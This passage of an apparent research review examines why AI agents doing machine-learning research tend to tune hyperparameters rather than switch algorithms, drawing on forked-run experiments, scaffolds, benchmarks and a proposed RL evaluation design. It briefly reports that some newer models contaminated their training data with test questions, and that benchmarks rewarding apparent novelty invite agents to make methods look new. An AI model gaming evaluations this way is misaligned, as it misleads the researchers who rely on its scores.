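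Longer runs didn't overcome the lock-in. With the added help, Lim and colleagues' agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as it did alone, but it used the extra tokens to refine the strategy it already had. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On AIME, roughly 14 million extra tokens yielded one more solved problem, which is within the noise. More reasoning per decision may have a different effect from more decisions, since the share of algorithmic submissions in *AI4AI-Bench* rose with reasoning effort.

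### Ordering a switch in the middle of a run

Lim and colleagues next made two copies of one unfinished run per test. They told one copy to switch to a specific method involving RL, and asked the other to reconsider its strategy without suggesting an alternative. Both copies had as much time left as the original run, which continued without either instruction.

| Branch | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
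|---|---|---|---|
| Original run continues | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Agent reconsiders | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Agent switches to RL | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The order to switch gave the highest score on all three tests, with a gain of 17.44 points on GSM8K, though the AIME differences are too small to mean much. All three agents that only reconsidered decided to keep supervised fine-tuning. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents fail to make the decision to switch, even when prompted to think about it. The order supplied the method as well as the decision, so the agent in these runs may also have failed to think of RL or to believe it would work.

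It's less certain that the gains came from a better strategy. The strategy gap in Lim and colleagues' formula is $V^* - V^*(s_1)$. On GSM8K, the original run scored 47.8, and the switch shows that $V^*$ is at least 65.2. Attributing the difference to strategy also requires knowing $V^*(s_1)$, the best score that supervised fine-tuning could reach.

Other runs suggest that supervised training could reach about the same score as RL. Three ordinary Opus 4.6 runs, with the same language model and time limit but no order to switch to RL, averaged 64.7% on GSM8K. Lim and colleagues describe a Claude Code run in which four supervised versions raised the score from 10% to 65% within four hours. On HumanEval, the run with 14 supervised variants levelled off at 102 or 103 of 164 problems, or about 63%, the same as after the ordered switch. The copied runs were therefore doing badly for supervised training,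 and carrying it out better might have raised their scores as much as RL did.

The experiment still shows that the agent could carry out a different strategy and that an outside instruction can rescue a stalled run. But the researchers chose when to intervene and which strategy to give the agent after seeing how each run ended, which a supervisor watching a live run couldn't do.

Guidance at the start of a run had a more limited effect. For AIME, a human reviewer rejected the agent's plan for supervised fine-tuning and asked it to spend most of its budget on RL. It did so and reached its best score within the first few training runs. It then adjusted the entropy coefficient and learning rate, repeated attempts that its journal already listed as failures, and mostly scored zero. It didn't return to its best saved model or reconsider its approach. Of the runs in the study, these come closest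 to matching the usual complaint about agents on RL tasks. They suggest that starting with RL doesn't prevent an agent from getting stuck adjusting hyperparameters.

### A scaffold that plans for switching

Lim and colleagues recommend making "continue or switch" an explicit decision after every evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) presents a scaffold that comes close. Before training, a planning agent consults a library of more than 300 papers and lists candidate methods for preparing data and training the model. In each round, an idea agent picks an earlier version of the training pipeline and proposes a change to one component. A builder agent implements the change, and a critic agent compares the result with the earlier version's.

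The system scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench with the LLM GLM-5.2. Claude Code with the same LLM scored 31.7, and Codex with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2. The training objective or data source changed between 37.5% of consecutive runs, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. (Lim and colleagues' figure for Claude Code was 4.5%, so the rate depends on the models and on how the researchers label a switch.)

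Tests on the smallest language model suggest that the planning stage and the restriction to one change at a time both help. The full system scored 37.8, compared with 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the restriction.

These results show that a scaffold can make agents switch more often, but they don't show that switching raised the scores. The higher rate is partly a result of the scaffold's rules, because every round has to change a component and a new data source counts as a switch. *TrainExplorer* gives no switch rates for the reduced versions of the scaffold, so readers can't tell whether scores fell because the agents explored less.

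The tool-calling test accounts for about 45% of the system's overall lead over Claude Code under the benchmark's weights. The system scored 92.0% on that test, and Claude Code scored 47.9%. But the Claude Code runs in Lim and colleagues' data averaged 86% on it without changing strategy, so much of the gain may reflect better execution. The system also beat Claude Code with the same LLM on the other six tests, by two to eight points.

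### Whether the findings apply to RL and to newer models

Most of this evidence comes from outside classic RL. An agent that post-trains a language model can usually find or generate example answers, so it can choose between supervised fine-tuning and RL, but an agent training a walking robot often has no examples to imitate. Under Lim and colleagues' scheme, a switch from PPO to SAC also counts as execution, so their 2.1% can't be used to estimate how often agents change an RL algorithm.

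The button-pressing and solution-file experiments show that LLMs can fail to act on what they know or see, but they are less directly relevant because they involve no algorithm design. The button-pressing models were also small. There is little evidence from RL itself, mainly the AIME runs and the replay-buffer task in *ResearchGym*, where the agents proposed new methods that were mostly variations on one idea.

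Newer models may also behave differently. Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 for their interventions because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or contaminated their training data, for instance with test questions. The best of their six Fable 5 runs reached 54.3% on HumanEval, above Opus 4.6's unaided average of 32.0%, while another spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training. They give no switch rate for these runs. In *AI4AI-Bench*, which tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, nearly half of the classified submissions changed the learning procedure, so current agents don't always limit themselves to tuning hyperparameters.

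Copying an unfinished run would be a good way to test for lock-in directly in RL. Suppose a PPO agent has reached a plateau in a maze. A researcher could copy its workspace and give each copy the same remaining budget:

- One agent continues as before.
- One reconsiders its approach.
- One receives a description of an exploration bonus, which rewards the policy for visiting new places, and can decide whether to use it.
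- One receives an order to implement the bonus.
- One receives working code for the bonus and an order to use it.
- In the last copy, a classical optimiser tunes the existing PPO program.

If a description of the method is enough, the agent lacked the idea. If only an order to switch works, the agent was unwilling to switch, and if only working code helps, it couldn't implement the method. The last copy tests whether good tuning would have gained just as much, which guards against the problem with the GSM8K comparison. Every branch would need several repeats because RL scores vary so much between seeds.

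## Causes in the task

An agent may also tune hyperparameters because that is the best use of its time. In MLGym's RL tasks, the agent starts with a working PPO program, has time for perhaps eight training runs of baseline length, and is told only to get the highest score. A human engineer in that position would probably start with the learning rate too.

### When tuning pays better

Suppose one tuning run has a 30% chance of raising the score by 4 points, an average gain of 1.2 points. (All numbers in this example are invented.) An algorithmic attempt has a 10% chance of raising the score by 15 points, but it takes four runs because the agent has to get new code working and find settings that suit it. The average gain is then 1.5 points per attempt, or 0.375 per run, less than a third of the average gain from a tuning run.

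More generally, let a tuning run gain $g$ points with probability $q$, and let an algorithmic attempt cost $c$ runs and gain $G$ points with probability $p$. The attempt is the better investment when

$$\frac{pG}{c} > qg, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c\,q\,g}{G}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 4 × 0.3 × 4 / 15 = 0.32. An agent that wants the highest score should try a new algorithm only if it gives the idea a better than 32% chance of working, which is a lot to expect of an untested idea. The threshold depends heavily on the task:

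| Task | Average gain per tuning run | Chance of success that an algorithmic attempt needs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.2 | 32% |
| New code is harder to debug, so an attempt takes eight runs | 1.2 | 64% |
| Good tools halve the cost of an attempt to two runs | 1.2 | 16% |
| Tuned baseline: a tuning run has a 5% chance of 2 points | 0.1 | 2.7% |

Tuning the baseline beforehand makes the largest difference. The algorithmic attempt then yields almost four times as much per run as tuning, even though its chance of success is still only 10%. Zhong and colleagues' control experiment is consistent with this, since plain tuning recovered a large share of the agent's gain mainly where the published settings were untuned.

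A larger budget has a similar effect, because the gains from tuning run out. Suppose tuning can gain at most 12 points, from three successful changes, a second successful algorithm adds nothing to the first, and the gains from tuning and from the algorithm add up. With eight runs, an agent gains 8.5 points on average if it only tunes and 6.3 if it spends half its runs on an algorithmic attempt. With 40 runs, it gains 12 points from tuning alone and 18.5 from 16 tuning runs and six algorithmic attempts, so trying new algorithms becomes worthwhile even though the agent is no more inventive.

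Real research tasks often need more time than benchmarks allow. Wu and colleagues report that agents took over 11 hours to reach their best performance on InnovatorBench's language-model tasks, whereas an average run on MLGym's RL tasks lasted two hours. Chi and colleagues point out that a researcher can screen an idea in minutes but may need a day-long run to settle whether it works, so their benchmark separates a short development phase from a longer final training run. But extra time alone isn't enough. In ResearchGym, most runs given a second 12 hours stayed on a plateau.

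The scoring rule can strengthen the incentive to tune. Over eight runs, the tuner in the example has a 94% chance of beating the baseline by any amount, compared with 19% for an agent that makes two algorithmic attempts. A benchmark that counts how often agents beat the baseline therefore favours tuning even more than one that averages their gains does. Requiring a minimum gain helps only if tuning can't reach it. With a threshold of 10 points, the tuner would still pass 45% of the time.

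Some scaffolds also discard any edit that doesn't raise the score immediately, so they can reject a good new loss before the agent finds the learning rate it needs. If only one in ten of the successful algorithms shows its gain on the first run, each run under this rule has a 1% chance of gaining 15 points, and the average gain per run falls from 0.375 to 0.15 points. The rule does little harm while easy gains remain, and the greedy agent in Zou and colleagues' study did best under those conditions. Tuning the baseline removes many of the easy gains, so anyone who tunes it should probably also relax the acceptance rule.

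The task can shape what an agent does even if the agent never makes these calculations. If most score gains come from tuning, a loop that keeps whatever raises the score will accumulate mostly tuning changes.

Nathani and colleagues designed MLGym to test whether agents can improve baseline code that is not state of the art. This is Level 1 of their six levels of research ability, which range from reproducing a paper (Level 0) to pursuing a research agenda for months or years (Level 5). A new method that sets records on several benchmarks belongs to Level 3, which MLGym does not target. An agent that finds a better learning rate for PPO has done what Level 1 requires, so its tuning is weak evidence that it couldn't do anything else.

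### RL's sensitivity to settings

Tuning is especially tempting in RL because settings have large effects. In a 2021 study, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied more than 50 implementation choices across tens of thousands of training runs with on-policy algorithms, which, like PPO, learn only from the current policy's experience. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 study found that details such as the policy's initial weights and the rescaling of observations can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Not all of these details are hyperparameters, as was also true in the comparison of PPO and TRPO.

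Omi and colleagues' own experiments provide newer evidence from offline RL and imitation learning, where the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. The researchers tuned ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets covering simulated robots, mazes and Atari games, and tried about 200 settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. This produced 162,864 trained policies and took nearly a million GPU-hours.

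Researchers compared how much scores varied between settings and between seeds for each of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Settings caused more variation in 92% of the combinations, or 83% after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two sources of variation were about equal. Tuning can therefore greatly improve a program with poor settings, but once the settings are good, further tuning may improve its score little more than changing the seed would.

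In the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials. An agent with time for only eight runs would use up its budget while scores were still rising quickly. On Atari, the best score kept rising throughout the search. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than the scores, so a search can find a good setting well before it can show which algorithm is better. On 49 datasets, for example, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ after Omi and colleagues tuned both.

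In Eimer and colleagues' sweeps, most algorithms depended mainly on a few hyperparameters, and which ones mattered often changed with the task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a small example with PPO. A simulated car learned perpendicular and diagonal parking with settings that failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward. To reach similar performance on parallel parking, they needed different learning rates, larger buffers and minibatches, and longer training.

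*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that an algorithm's performance is often due mostly to its hyperparameters rather than its mathematical properties. One of its examples is Rainbow, an extension of DQN that became significantly stronger with proper tuning. Human researchers have evidently left room for large tuning gains in published RL programs, so it's unsurprising that agents find them.

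### Working code or empty modules

In the DiscoGen paper, Goldie and colleagues attribute some of the tuning to the starting code. They argue that a full implementation can limit an agent's creativity, just as examples in a prompt can make an LLM's answers less varied, and they cite MLGym as a case where agents fell back on hyperparameter tuning. Nathani and three other MLGym researchers co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who know the MLGym runs well. But they proposed this explanation after the runs, and the MLGym experiments didn't include the same tasks without the starting code.

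A DiscoGen task can start the agent with standard code for the modules it may edit, or with only an empty template that specifies the required inputs and outputs. The researchers compared the two versions using one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in eight areas of machine learning where experiments run quickly. Two of these areas were in RL (on-policy learning with PPO and off-policy learning with DQN).

| Starting point | Valid solutions | Elo rating |
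|---|---|---|
| Working code | 92.4% | 1101 |
| Empty modules | 75.4% | 899 |

Given the difference in ratings, an entry developed from working code should win about 76% of its matches against one developed from empty modules. Part of this lead may reflect the higher success rate, because DiscoGen's usual rating method penalises failed attempts. An agent that starts with working code also has something valid to submit even if all its own ideas fail.

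Goldie and colleagues read some of the algorithms that agents developed from working code and found that they often stayed close to the original. This is consistent with their criticism of MLGym, but they describe the reading as non-exhaustive and do not count how many changes were tuning and how many were algorithmic. They also give no such count for the empty modules, where an agent could write the standard PPO loss from memory and then tune its constants. They ask whether successful solutions merely reproduce baselines and adjust the hyperparameters, but answer only with two hand-picked algorithms that transferred well. Two examples can show that agents sometimes do more than this, but not how often they do.

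The experiment therefore shows that working code made these tasks easier for one model. It didn't test whether working code also made the model less inventive, and the results don't include separate figures for RL. A direct test would be to give the same agent the same RL task with working code and with empty modules, then label the edits in both cases by the same rule. Including both tuned and untuned versions of the working code would show whether agents tune because they are given an implementation or because its settings are bad.

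A second DiscoGen experiment concerns how much of the program the agent may change. The researchers took on-policy RL, with its six modules, and tested three LLMs on all 63 combinations of one or more editable modules. For every model, the success rate fell as the number of editable modules rose. Across all 14 areas, the fall was steep:

| Model | Valid solutions, one editable module | Valid solutions, all modules editable |
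|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% |

Some decline is inevitable when every module starts empty, because one broken module can stop the whole program. If an agent had a 90% chance of writing each of six modules correctly, and errors were independent, all six would work 53% of the time. Starting from working code should reduce the decline, since the agent could leave most modules unchanged, but the experiment didn't test this.

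More freedom can therefore push an agent towards tuning. It lets the agent try more ambitious algorithms, but if it also makes them more likely to crash, $p$ falls and $c$ rises in the formula above. Newer models may handle this freedom better.

### A benchmark for new methods

If the task causes agents to tune hyperparameters, they should produce more new methods on a task that rewards only new methods. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) built *MLRC-BENCH* with that aim. They chose seven competitions from recent machine learning conferences, none of them in RL, and excluded problems that an exhaustive hyperparameter search or a standard algorithm could solve. The tasks include merging language models, predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a model forget some of its training data.

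Each task comes with a simple working baseline. The agent can change only the folder that contains the method, and the evaluation scripts are read-only. After every change, the system saves a copy of the code. At the end, it takes the version with the best development score and runs it on hidden test data. Agents had 50 steps and five hours per attempt, or twice as much for the rainfall task.

The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that the agent closes. A score of 0 matches the baseline, 100 matches the best human entry, and a negative score means the agent made the program worse. The table gives each model's best score from eight attempts.

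| Model | Rainfall | Backdoor triggers | Average of the other five tasks | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-exp-1206 | 43.1 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.5 | 11.5 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5 | 10.4 | −4.0 | 5.4 |
| o3-mini | 25.1 | 6.2 | −0.4 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6 | 39.9 | −18.2 | −5.2 |

The best model closed only 9.3% of the gap, and most of that came from two tasks, rainfall and backdoor triggers. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. The baseline was hardly better than guessing on backdoor triggers, where the agent has to recover hidden phrases that make a tampered language model misbehave. Claude's average is negative because of a single result, −94.7 on the forgetting task.

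Supplying ideas didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's average fell from 5.4 to 3.5 with ideas from top competitors or leading papers, but rose to 7.1 with ideas from another LLM. Human ideas did make it more likely that at least one of several attempts would close 5% of the gap. Poor debugging probably contributed to the weak results, since Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code. Gemini's runs also tended to produce longer and slower programs without a matching gain in performance.

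The benchmark excludes problems that tuning can solve, which removes an easy way to score (lowering $qg$) but doesn't make a new method more likely to work (leaving $p$ unchanged). The researchers didn't count tuning changes, so we can't tell from their results whether agents tuned less than they did on MLGym. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models might do much better.

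An LLM also rated how innovative each solution was. These ratings had almost no correlation with performance (−0.06), so a benchmark that rewarded apparent novelty would encourage agents to make their methods look new without making them perform better.

### A task that separates tuning from algorithm design

The following example specification would make hyperparameter tuning a poor use of the agent's training runs without forbidding it. The agent works on a PPO task with two development environments and eight hidden ones. It gets 40 training runs, each taking an estimated 15 minutes on one GPU, for a total of ten GPU-hours.

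| Item | Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | Try 50 settings of the starting code, with three seeds in both development environments | 75 GPU-hours, once per task |
| Automatic tuning of every submission | Run the same search on the submitted code | 75 GPU-hours per submission |
| Limited editable modules | Let the agent edit the loss and the advantage estimate, and restore all other files before scoring | A few days of programming |
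| Hidden environments | Train the tuned submission in eight new environments, with ten seeds each | 20 GPU-hours per submission |
| Fresh seeds | Retrain it in the development environments on ten new seeds | 5 GPU-hours per submission |
| Published edit log | Release the code, settings, seed and score of every run | About three hours to read 40 edits |

Fifty trials for the tuned baseline is the upper end of the range that Omi and colleagues recommend as a practical compromise. Their evidence comes from offline RL, so the organisers should check that the score has levelled off and extend the search if it hasn't. The baseline also needs final runs on the fresh seeds and hidden environments, which add 25 GPU-hours per task.

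With **automatic tuning**, the agent has to list every constant in its modules and give a range for each, so that it can't hide tuned numbers in the new code. An optimiser such as TPE then chooses the values, using the same number of trials for every submission. The agent gains nothing by spending its own runs on settings the optimiser would find anyway, and a good algorithm with a bad learning rate still gets a fair test. RL researchers already do this by hand. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) describes 21 sweeps of 20 complete trials each, or 420 training runs, to give each method in each environment the same treatment.

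AlgoPerf, a benchmark for neural-network training algorithms outside RL, has an alternative that takes less compute. In its self-tuning competition, a single configuration must succeed on all nine training tasks (*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, 2026). This shifts the work of tuning to the entrant and rewards algorithms that need little of it. In RL, the same rule could reject useful algorithms whose best settings differ between environments, as PPO's did in the parking tasks.

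DiscoGen's results suggest letting the agent edit only one or two modules and supplying working code for them. The agent then can't change the batch size, network or training time, so a gain can't come from simply training a bigger model for longer. The restriction also excludes some good ideas. For example, an agent that can edit only the loss couldn't invent prioritised replay, so a set of tasks should open different modules in different tasks.

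**Hidden environments.** Using eight hidden environments is a compromise between reliability and compute. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 datasets from their robot and maze tasks, the winning algorithm differed from the overall winner roughly 20% to 25% of the time. With 25 datasets, this fell to about 10%. Comparing one submission with one baseline may be more stable than picking a winner from ten algorithms, but a narrow lead over eight environments would still be weak evidence. The table's figure of 20 GPU-hours applies if the submission and the baseline keep the settings found in the development environments. Tuning each program again in all eight hidden environments would take 300 GPU-hours.

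**Fresh seeds.** *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), a study of RL in a game based on Agar.io, used three seeds for every setting during tuning, then ten additional runs for the best setting. Separating tuning runs from final runs in this way works here too. According to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many studies neglect the variation between independent runs on a single task, so the organisers should publish every individual score as well as the average.

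Storing a published edit log costs almost nothing, but someone has to label the edits, and a second person should check a sample. Future LLMs may also train on the released solutions, after which a good result could come from memory. Organisers can delay the release or keep some tasks private.

Scoring one submission takes about 100 GPU-hours, ten times what the agent uses for training, and each repeat of the agent's run requires the same amount again. Organisers who don't have enough compute for all this should start with the tuned baseline, which they only have to produce once. In the invented example, it lowers the required chance of success for a new algorithm from 32% to under 3%.
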